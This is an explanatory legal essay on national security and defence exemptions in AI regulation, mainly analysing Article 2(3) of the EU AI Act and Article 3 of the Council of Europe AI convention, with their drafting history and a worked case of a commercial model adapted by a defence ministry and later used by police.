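# National Security Exemptions in AI Laws and Treaties, and Whether Frontier AI Agreements Will Inherit Them

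## What a national security exemption does

A national security exemption frees military, defence or intelligence work from some or all of the rules in a law or treaty. Trade agreements and data protection laws have had such exemptions for decades, and legislators and diplomats have included them in the first general rules on artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one. So does the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. In the United States, the rules on civilian federal agencies' use of AI exclude "national security systems", a legal category covering government information systems used for intelligence, military and related work.

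Attention has since moved to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to possible international agreements on how states and companies develop or use it. Such an agreement would have to address armed forces and intelligence agencies, even if only to exclude them. The wording matters because "exemption" can refer to several legal devices with very different effects.

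### The legal devices

The bluntest kind of exemption is the scope exclusion, a clause that puts a class of activities outside the law or treaty. Article 2 of the AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems to the extent that companies or governments market or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ministry that relies on a scope exclusion has to establish only that its activity belongs to the excluded class. The law or treaty does not then require it to show that the activity was necessary or did no more harm than it had to. Other law still applies to the ministry. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report on the AI convention that excluded security activities must still comply with the human rights treaties a state has joined.

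A limitation clause keeps the activity under the rules but lets the state restrict a particular right or duty if it can justify doing so. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects private life but allows a government to interfere with it for national security only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. Under the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a guide to similar clauses in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a "necessary" restriction must rest on a ground listed in the Covenant, answer a pressing public need and pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The state must show all this and choose the least restrictive means that will work, and people must have some way to challenge abuse. The Covenant also permits derogation, a temporary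 suspension of some duties in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must proclaim the emergency and notify the other parties.

The difference between excluding and limiting came up during negotiations on the AI convention. CINGO, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* that the text should either not mention national security or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, subject to the usual tests in the European Convention on Human Rights. Its reason was that the United States, Canada and Japan might join the AI convention but are not bound by the European one, so the tests would apply to them only if the AI convention repeated them.

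A self-judging clause lets the state that invokes it decide, wholly or largely, whether its conditions are met. Schill and Briese's *If the State Considers* (2009) defines these clauses as provisions that let states escape an obligation based on their own "subjective appreciation" of the circumstances, and treats wording like that in its title as the usual sign of one. The best-known example, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (the 1947 treaty behind today's world trade rules), lets a party take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

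Courts have narrowed this freedom without removing it. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use such discretion in good faith and that the court may check whether it has. World Trade Organization panels later required at least a plausible link between the measure and the security interest. Russia passed that test in 2019, but Saudi Arabia failed part of it in 2020 over its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari company's channels. Some governments have written treaties to avoid even this light review. A footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru requires a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Even in a treaty with no scope exclusion, a clause that strong could leave a defence ministry nearly as free as an exclusion would.

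A waiver is narrower. It is an official decision to release a particular body or project from a rule that otherwise still applies. For example, an agency head might excuse one AI tool from a test that every other tool must pass.

A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for itself. This is essentially the UN International Law Commission's definition, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). In 2006, for example, Armenia entered a reservation in the United Nations treaty records stating that it was not bound by Article 66 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers the settlement of disputes. Treaties can forbid reservations, and the AI convention forbids all but one, which is for federal states. Governments that wanted national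 security left out therefore had to get the exclusion into the treaty's text, where it benefits every party.

### Purpose, actor and activity

Any exclusion needs a test for what it covers. Under a purpose test, coverage depends on what the system is for. The AI Act uses this test and applies the exclusion "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that builds a system only for an army is outside the Act along with the army.

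An actor test depends on who runs the system, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has leaned toward this approach. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reads the court's judgment on the retention of phone and internet records, *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), as confining the national security exception in EU law to purely governmental work. On this reading, EU rules apply once a government obliges private firms to take part, provided the work is in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act's purpose test arguably conflicts with this.

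An activity test looks at what people do with a system. The Council of Europe's convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and its drafters gave as examples planning, data collection, model building, fine-tuning, testing, supply, operation and retirement. An exclusion based on activity can exempt one stage of a system's life and leave the rest under the rules. In practice, clauses mix the tests. The convention's own exclusion covers lifecycle activities only if they relate to protecting national security interests, so it also tests purpose.

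Each test has a weakness. A purpose test depends on intentions, which outsiders cannot easily see and which may change after the sale. An actor test is easier to check, but it treats an intelligence agency's payroll software the same as its surveillance software, and it gives governments a reason to bring sensitive work in-house. An activity test requires someone to separate stages that engineers combine. The Council of Europe acknowledges that these stages often repeat and need not come in order.

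### National security, national defence and public security

National defence means the activities of armed forces and their support, and treaties usually give it its own clause. National security is wider and includes intelligence work and much counter-terrorism. Public security means protection against crime and serious disorder. The police normally handle it, and AI laws usually still cover it.

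The scope of national security varies between legal texts. The EU's court defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The Siracusa Principles are stricter, allowing a government to invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force, and never against merely local threats to law and order.

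Classifying a threat as a matter of national security can greatly change what a state may do about it. In *La Quadrature du Net* the judges held that a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable could justify ordering telecoms firms to keep everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Fighting serious crime could justify only targeted retention. But national security overlaps with public security, which another EU regulation describes in terms of threats to the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population, and even risks to military interests. Terrorism and cyberattacks fit either category. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article points out that the remaining difference is one of severity and timing, which a developer can hardly apply when putting a product on the market.

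EU member states define their own essential security interests, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

### What "precedent" can mean

Treaty-making has no equivalent of common-law precedent, which requires judges to follow earlier rulings, so the drafters of a new treaty do not have to copy an exclusion from an old one. Existing law can help with interpretation once a treaty is in place. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, uses the AI Act as a guide to the AI convention, relying on a Vienna Convention provision that lets interpreters take account of other relevant rules between the parties.

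Drafters still copy from earlier texts. The AI Act's exclusion repeats, almost word for word, language that member states put forward in 2021 for the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. The Council of Europe's drafters took their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, partly to harmonise terms across countries, and based most of their closing provisions on a set of model clauses. Investment treaties also reuse earlier wording. The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (ISDC) finds that EU agreements closely follow the security exception in the world trade agreement on services, while the United States continues to use its own long-standing formula.

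Earlier treaties also shape what governments expect others to ask of them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a security clause in a treaty between Nicaragua and the United States as self-judging, because it lacked the words "it considers". The United States then made such words standard in its investment treaties. Some states that accepted the stronger American footnote, which prescribes what tribunals must find, later used it in agreements with third countries. Drafters also cite older clauses for reassurance. The Council of Europe, for example, defended its reservation for federal states by listing treaties with comparable provisions, going back to the Refugee Convention of 1951.

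An institution's mandate can also influence the exemptions in its agreements and laws. The Council of Europe's founding Statute places national defence outside the organisation's scope, and the drafters of the AI convention took the wording of their defence exemption from it. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this provision as one reason for the AI Act's military exclusion. The influence of a mandate would not carry over to negotiations under a body whose charter has no such limit, although copied wording and settled expectations could.

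### One case and two questions

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to a defence ministry. The ministry fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected data) for intelligence work, and later the police begin to use the same system. This sequence is realistic because useful AI often starts with commercial providers before armed forces adopt it, and security agencies increasingly work alongside the police.

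The initial training is easy to classify because a private firm does it for no particular security purpose. The tests give different results for the sale. A purpose test exempts the supply of a version solely for intelligence work, but an actor test does not, because the seller is a private company. Under an activity test, the sale is exempt only if supplying a tool counts as part of the intelligence work. Fine-tuning adds a difficulty because the ministry's system still contains the general model that the company sells to everybody else, including any faults. When the police take over the system, someone must decide whether testing and documentation duties that did not apply to the ministry now apply in full, and whether they fall on the company, the ministry or the police. The AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and American federal policy differ on which of these steps are exempt.

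The negotiators of a frontier AI agreement would face the same sequence, except that they might be trying to control the model itself and not just a particular use of it. Forecasting whether such agreements will exclude military and national security activities means estimating what governments will accept. Whether an agreement should exclude these activities depends on its purpose, and on whether it could still achieve that purpose without covering military AI.

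## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is mainly a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and sets testing, documentation and human oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or model and supply it under their own name, and some fall on deployers, who use a system. Article 2 sets the Act's limits, and its third paragraph contains the military and national security exclusion.

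### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under the first of the paragraph's three parts, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not "in any event" affect member states' competences concerning national security. A competence is a legal power to act, and the EU's treaties divide these powers between the Union and its members. This part does not mention systems or models, and it protects a state's powers even when the state has entrusted the work to someone else, such as a contractor. It does not define how far those powers extend.

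The middle part deals with three separate events in EU product law: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It excludes each event "where and in so far" as the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use or starts using its own. Use covers what happens afterwards. Because of the words "where and in so far", the exclusion applies to each event rather than to the product, so the Act can cover a company's sale of a system without covering an army's use of it.

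The word "exclusively" matters most when AI systems are sold, because it restricts companies with both national security and other customers more than the agencies that buy from them. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) give the example of a company that offers remote biometric identification for both police work and national security. Such systems recognise people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The company must comply with the Act, because a single civilian or police purpose is enough to bring its product within the rules. An intelligence agency that uses the same product only to gather intelligence remains exempt.

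The phrase "with or without modification" means that the exemption applies whether a ministry uses commercial software unchanged or rebuilds it. Elsewhere in the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but because of this phrase, an army that modifies a system purely for its own military purposes does not.

The words "regardless of the type of entity" extend the exclusion to private contractors, but also mean that a body is not exempt just because it works in security. The European Commission states that the Act covers the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

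The last part of Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that stay outside the EU if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally covers a foreign provider or deployer if people in the EU use the system's output, a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their systems elsewhere. Under the exemption, an American company could run an image-analysis system on its own servers and send the results to a European defence ministry, and neither would have any obligations under the Act for that system.

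### Recital 24 and systems that change use

Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, guide interpretation but are not binding on their own. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion separately for defence and for national security. On defence, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and the particular nature of national and common EU defence policies. Those policies are subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force and in other military activities. On national security, it cites the member states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2), the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern that work.

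The two justifications therefore assume different substitutes for the Act. For defence, the substitute is mostly international humanitarian law. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) lists the 1907 Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions among the rules that apply, but notes that enforcement comes years after the harm, if at all. For national security, the substitute is whatever each state has enacted. The paper's Dutch example favours the governments' case, because the Netherlands' Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 requires its services to ensure the quality of their data and the trustworthiness of their algorithmic models, similar to what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. But the exclusion applies equally to states with weaker laws and intelligence services with poor records.

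Recital 24 also covers systems that change use. If someone uses a military or intelligence system for another purpose, such as humanitarian work, law enforcement or public security, the Act applies, even if the use is temporary. The entity making the new use must ensure that the system complies, unless it already does. The European Commission adds that compliance must be verified before the new use begins. Conversely, a civilian system leaves the Act's scope when an army or intelligence agency uses it for excluded purposes.

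### How the exclusion grew

The exemption in the Commission's April 2021 proposal was much narrower. It covered only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital confined this to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired negotiations between national governments in the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text that added national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, sets the two versions side by side.

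ECNL and seven other organisations proposed a narrower exemption. They would have replaced "military purposes" with military or defence operations under the common foreign policy, and made any national security exemption "without prejudice" to EU law that already applied to the activity. ECNL also asked whether the draft exemption covered a company that developed a military system without a government contract, or an army that used facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission. The final exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover the company, and the addition of "defence" makes it easier for governments to argue that it covers the peacekeeping mission.

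The Council settled its negotiating position under the Czech presidency in late 2022. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) uses minutes of closed meetings of member states' ambassadors to show who pressed for the wider exclusion. On 18 November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position at a later meeting. The word "maintained" fits the earlier drafting, since national security had been in the Council's text for about a year and France was by then defending the wider exclusion rather than introducing it.

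The final talks between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission began on 6 December 2023. Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. An unnamed source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over the exclusion was among the toughest and that "we lost it". The final clause adds national security, defence and the provision on outputs to the Commission's proposal, and replaces "developed" with references to supply and first use. Many other countries' AI frameworks have comparable exclusions, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

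Legislators reopened the Act in 2026 for reasons unrelated to Article 2(3), which appears to stand as adopted in 2024. Stieffatre's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* describes a compromise drafted by Cyprus that tried to balance simplification against the EU's powers to control AI models. France and Spain had also asked for a ban on models likely to generate sexual deepfakes. The revision also covered the timetable, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now calls August 2026 the "original" date for many of the high-risk rules.

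### Article 4(2) and La Quadrature du Net

The governments' legal case starts from Article 4(2), under which national security remains each member state's sole responsibility. If the EU has no power over the subject, it cannot tell an intelligence service how to test its software. The Act rests on the Treaty's powers over the internal market and data protection, not security. Constantino and van der Linden suggest that the Commission was trying to avoid challenges from member states on this point.

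ECNL answered that the Act regulates products, not security policy. Its requirements are basic, such as accuracy, robustness and security, and an agency doing sensitive work needs reliable tools at least as much as a bank does. ECNL added that the EU shares power with its members over "freedom, security and justice", so internal security is not wholly a national matter. This is a good argument against the view that the EU could not have regulated any part of the field. It is a weaker argument for the Act's supervision, because an authority that inspects an intelligence agency's system may learn what the agency is looking for.

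The more serious legal objection comes from *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice's 2020 judgment on telecoms records. The Court held that EU law applies to security measures that impose duties on private companies in a field EU law touches, and excluded only measures a state carries out entirely by itself.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in her Verfassungsblog article that Article 2(3) ignores this distinction, since it excludes private and public bodies alike. She also treats the Court's case law on this point as part of primary law, which ranks with the treaties and above an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act. If she is right, the Court could read the exclusion narrowly or decline to apply it where a government works through private firms. A narrow reading is more likely, because the Court has long held that security exceptions to EU law must be interpreted strictly.

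Whether the conflict is real depends on what the 2020 ruling established. The judges were interpreting legislation on electronic communications, which governs the conduct of private providers. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, want courts to apply the ruling strictly to AI, but they list as an open question whether it extends that far. Constantino and van der Linden claim only that the Treaty does not require an exclusion, not that it forbids one. EU legislators may leave a subject out of a regulation for policy reasons, as they did with scientific research and personal hobbies, and other EU law still applies to it. The ruling therefore undermines the claim that Article 4(2) forced the legislators to exclude national security, but it gives much less support to the claim that they acted unlawfully in choosing to do so.

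Data protection law makes the AI Act's national security exemption matter less in practice. It has its own national security exclusion, but Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court's case law confines that exclusion to purely governmental processing. If an agency's AI system relies on personal data that a telecoms company or the police first collected, data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The systems that fall outside these rules use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. The rules protect against surveillance, but they would not require anyone to test whether a model could help to attack a power grid.

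### Telling national security from public security

Since the police remain under the Act and intelligence agencies largely do not, the boundary between national and public security determines in many cases whether the Act applies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court distinguished the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat and the specific circumstances behind it. A threat to national security differs from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, and from the risk of serious crime. The Court later added in *SpaceNet* that even a foreseeable threat requires that "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen". Other judgments place road safety and the administration of justice outside national security.

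By this standard, evidence that a particular group is planning to bomb a parliament would qualify, whereas a wish to monitor demonstrations in case one turns violent would not. But the Court developed the test to judge data retention orders. Article 2(3) depends on the purpose of a system, contains no necessity test and does not mention threats. An agency may run the same software for years while the threats it deals with change. Prabu and Wisniak urge campaigners to ask courts to apply the Court's conditions, such as prior judicial authorisation and time limits, to the AI Act's exclusion. That would make the exclusion more like a limitation clause, which is a large change to ask of judges when the legislators chose a scope exclusion.

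### Does the exclusion cover models?

The middle part of Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", which the Act distinguishes from models. Recital 97, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act's duties on general-purpose AI apply to models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, with some exemptions. If their models pose "systemic risk", they must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These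 duties have applied since August 2025. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

A company that builds a large model only for defence customers could therefore have to follow the Act's rules for the model even though its system is exempt. The lack of an exemption for models may be an oversight. The Commission's original proposal had no rules on general-purpose models, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Council and the Parliament added them later, while the rest of the Act continued to target systems.

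The neighbouring paragraphs make it less likely that the military exclusion omits models by oversight. In the Slovenian compromise of 2021, the exclusions for military purposes, for scientific research and for development work all referred only to AI systems. In the final Act, the last two refer to "AI systems or AI models", while the military exclusion, though also reworded, still refers only to systems. A court that reads the text literally would have good reason to treat the difference as deliberate.

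Even so, the duties on models depend on someone "placing on the market" a general-purpose model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how that phrase applies to AI companies that use their own models internally. It cites EU product guidance that defines commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". A contractor's sale of a model to a single ministry seems to meet that definition. A ministry that trains its own model and never supplies it to anyone is less likely to be covered, although Pistillo argues that some in-house use by companies could also count. He concedes that this reading may strain the natural meaning of the words.

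The Act is harder to apply to a contractor that builds its own model into a finished military system. Pistillo reads Recital 97 to mean that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has integrated it into a system and put that system into service. But if the Act does not apply to the military system, it is unclear whether supplying that system can trigger duties for the model inside it. The question does not arise for a model trained for one narrow task, such as classifying sonar signals, because such a model is not general-purpose.

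The opening part of Article 2(3) gives governments their best legal argument. It is not limited to AI systems, and requiring a contractor to notify the Commission of a secret intelligence model could plausibly "affect" national security competences. It covers entities that a member state has "entrusted" with security tasks, which fits a contractor working to a government order. It fits less well a company that builds a defence model on its own initiative and offers it to several ministries. It also mentions only national security, so a government relying on it for a battlefield model would have to argue that national security includes defence. Recital 24 supports that argument by citing Article 4(2) TEU for both.

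Most likely, a model that a state commissions for intelligence work is exempt from the duties, while a model that a company also sells commercially is not. A hypothetical model built only for defence falls between the two, and the literal text appears to cover it. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices restate the exclusion for AI systems but leave this point open.

### Objections and replies

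Much of the civil society criticism concerns the "national security" label itself. ECNL fears that a government could revive a banned practice by applying that label, and the European Commission's guidelines partly confirm this concern. The Act restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public places to a few situations, but an intelligence agency, or a company working for one, may use the same technology to gather intelligence without those restrictions.

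Most evidence that governments stretch the national security label comes from outside the Act. In 2018, the Spanish organisation Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and the government refused on national security grounds. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for withholding a welfare algorithm from its equality commissioner. Neither program, both cited by Prabu and Wisniak, has any obvious connection with national security. But courts can provide a remedy, as Spain's Supreme Court did in 2025 when it rejected the government's argument and ordered access to the code. Hungary's use of facial recognition against people attending banned Pride events is weaker evidence, since its government had not invoked the exclusion.

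Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expected the exclusions to have little effect, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied in the same article that such protection usually arrives after the violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Her argument is the stronger one for secret systems, since people rarely sue over a tool they do not know about. The article overstates the exclusion when it suggests that the police could freely monitor protests whenever they had national security concerns. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act still covers police work, including protection against threats to public security, so a government would have to defend the claim that a protest threatened the state. The Act does give the police generous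 exceptions, and Statewatch's *Automating Authority* documents how police bodies lobbied for them, but those are separate from Article 2(3).

Another objection is that military systems will enter civilian life with no usable record of how their makers built them. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights said that a check at the point of transfer comes too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that defence AI has no governance, calling procurement, certification and operational standards "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX remained sceptical and argued that systems which keep changing need continuous monitoring.

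Gambula's point answers the charge of lawlessness but not Ajanovic's charge. A military standard may cover whether a system works in combat without requiring a record of the information about bias or consent that a civilian regulator would need. The EU also funds such systems through the European Defence Fund, which has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project developing AI for military settings where data is scarce, and €13.5 million into a project on automated cyber defence. The Commission told Besliu that the fund's role is research and development and "does not go further than that", so no EU body follows the systems afterwards.

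Critics on the defence side say the exclusion is too narrow. *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (Encompass, January 2024) called exempting armed forces "easier said than done". The rule on mixed purposes supports that view, since a supplier with both police and military customers has to comply with the Act or develop a separate military version. Vogiatzoglou expects many suppliers to find a separate version unprofitable, in which case the Act would indirectly raise the standard of what armies buy. This may hold for software with a large civilian market, but it is less likely for companies whose main customers are defence ministries.

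### The defence-ministry case

The Act treats each step differently when a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to a defence ministry, the ministry adapts it for intelligence work, and the police then start to use it.

Most of the Act does not apply while the company is training the model, because Article 2(8) excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, whether or not the work is for defence. Once the company offers the model to ordinary customers, it must meet the duties for general-purpose models, and if the model poses systemic risk, the company's assessments must also cover the development stage. The sale to the ministry does not remove any of these duties. Any complete system the company also supplies, such as a chatbot, is exempt only if the company markets that version exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

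The Act does not cover the ministry's fine-tuning or its intelligence work, even though the ministry started from a commercial product and changed it heavily. The fine-tuning does not necessarily make the ministry a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, notes that under Commission guidance a downstream modifier becomes a provider only in certain circumstances. The ministry could in any case invoke its national security competence. Data protection law may still apply if the ministry uses records that telecoms companies first collected.

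The system comes within the Act when the police take it over, even temporarily. Under Recital 24, the police, as the new user, must make sure that it complies. The Act bans using it to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether individuals will commit crimes. Many other police uses count as high-risk, and anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The police could therefore have to produce risk assessments and technical documentation for a system they did not build. The company can supply records for the original model, but only the ministry knows what data it added, and its records may be secret. Article 2(3) and Recital 24 do not oblige the ministry to hand them over. If it refuses, the police cannot lawfully use the system for high-risk work once the high-risk requirements apply, unless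 they can establish compliance some other way.

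## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence places its duties on states, whereas most of the AI Act's duties fall on companies. States that join must take measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention mainly adds procedures and creates no new human rights. States must ensure that the risks of AI systems are assessed and reduced, and that people whose rights a system significantly affects can get information about it and challenge its decisions. States must apply these requirements to public authorities and to firms working for them, but may use "other appropriate measures" for the rest of the private sector. Article 3 excludes national security, research and national defence, each in different terms.

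### The three exclusions

The national security clause is Article 3(2) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it could still choose to apply it to some or all of the work of its intelligence services. The clause operates "with the understanding that" the activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes.

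The research exemption in Article 3(3) is mandatory. The convention "shall not apply" to research and development on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory trial on synthetic data would be exempt, but a trial of facial recognition on a busy street probably would not. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report states that a system released after such research should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. A developer that keeps no records during the exempt period may therefore have trouble showing compliance later.

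Article 3(4), a single sentence, excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. It gives parties no choice, makes no exception for risky testing and does not mention human rights. It also lacks the AI Act's requirement that the purpose be exclusively military. Read literally, "matters relating to" could cover an army's recruitment software as well as its targeting software.

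EU documents blur the difference between the convention's optional security clause and its absolute defence clause. The European Commission (2025), when it proposed that the EU ratify the convention, described national security activities as "excluded from the scope". A draft decision of the Council of the EU (2025) used the same words, and the fuller copy on EU Monitor justifies them by citing the AI Act's exclusion and the EU treaty article that leaves national security to member states. This makes little practical difference for the EU because, as Stoyanova notes, it has decided to implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, so activities those laws exclude remain excluded. But the description is inaccurate for a country such as Norway or Japan, which could join and still apply the convention to its security agencies.

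### What the Explanatory Report adds

Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report extends the security exclusion to anyone carrying out security activities, "regardless of the type of entities", so it can cover a contractor as well as a ministry. It also explains that, under the proviso, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The paragraph qualifies the requirement of necessity and proportionality with "as applicable", because each state is bound only by the human rights treaties it has joined.

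The report also narrows the exclusion for dual-use systems, which have both security and civilian uses. These stay under the convention insofar as their makers or users intend them for purposes other than national security. Under the AI Act, by contrast, one civilian purpose brings a company's whole product within the rules at the point of sale. The convention treats each use separately, so a state could exempt an intelligence agency's use of a translation model but would still have to address the risks of using the same model in an asylum office.

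The convention also covers ordinary policing, including work against threats to public security, unless a party's national security interests are at stake. It clearly covers a fraud investigation, but it may not cover a police inquiry into a suspected terrorist cell. The report offers no test for deciding, such as how severe the threat is or how soon it might materialise.

By its own terms, the Explanatory Report is an aid to understanding the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation of it. This matters because Article 3 mentions neither dual-use systems nor the police. The report's point about dual use would probably hold without it, since the treaty text excludes activities, not systems. Its point about policing is easier to dispute, because a government could argue that much police intelligence is "related to" national security. Stoyanova still treats the report as an important source,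 and regards the published drafts as preparatory work, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows interpreters to consult as a supplementary aid.

### Why defence is outside

The defence clause repeats Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute almost word for word, replacing the organisation's name with "this Convention". Paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report identifies this source and adds that other international law still covers military AI.

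Babická and Giacomin's *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* accepts that weapons, military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations are outside the Council of Europe's powers, but argues that the Council's human rights law still applies to defence. Other parts of the Statute give the Council authority over human rights, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to suspend some duties in time of war, which would be pointless if those duties did not apply in war. The argument shows that the Statute did not oblige the drafters to exclude every matter "relating to" defence from a human rights treaty. Even so, repeating the Statute was the easy course, and some outside groups expected it. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, accepted the defence exclusion as a consequence of the mandate and asked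 only for a pledge to prevent an arms race and the spread of autonomous weapons, which the treaty does not contain.

Article 1(d) does not mention national security, so the security clause needed another justification. Japan raised the problem early, asking in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) what "national defense" meant compared with the broader "national security". It also doubted that anyone could sharply separate intended uses during design and development, when most AI could still serve either purpose.

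### How the security clause changed

In June 2022 the chair of the negotiating committee circulated the first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). It excluded defence from its scope, but not national security. A limitation clause let states restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to human review of an AI decision, in the interests of national security, but only by law and where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The draft's other duties had no security exception. They included a ban on public authorities using AI with biometrics to identify people, which would have applied to intelligence services as well as the police.

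By January 2023, the draft no longer listed banned practices. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) still excluded AI "used for purposes related to national defense" and had no exclusion for national security. Its limitation clause no longer named security, and allowed restrictions on redress and procedural safeguards for any "legitimate public interest" if they were necessary and proportionate.

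The chair proposed a different approach that July. In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), the article on scope did not exclude security or defence. A separate passage allowed exceptions to the convention's principles only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them for purposes such as national security and defence. This would have kept intelligence agencies and armies under the convention without giving them stricter human rights duties than they already had. The committee had not yet discussed the proposal.

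The committee's next draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, set out four alternatives for national security:

- Option A was a scope exclusion for AI used to protect "essential national security interests", including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. It applied only "if" the activities complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.
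- Option A2 was similar but left out democratic institutions, and the reference to intelligence work was still in dispute.
- Option B protected a state's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its national security, consistent with its international obligations. This is the language of a self-judging clause.
- Option C let a state restrict particular provisions if the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests and complied with international law. It was the closest of the four to a limitation clause.

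The same draft put the defence exclusion back in as a proposal. National security was still one of the unresolved points in February 2024 (ANSA, 2024), and negotiators finished the text in March.

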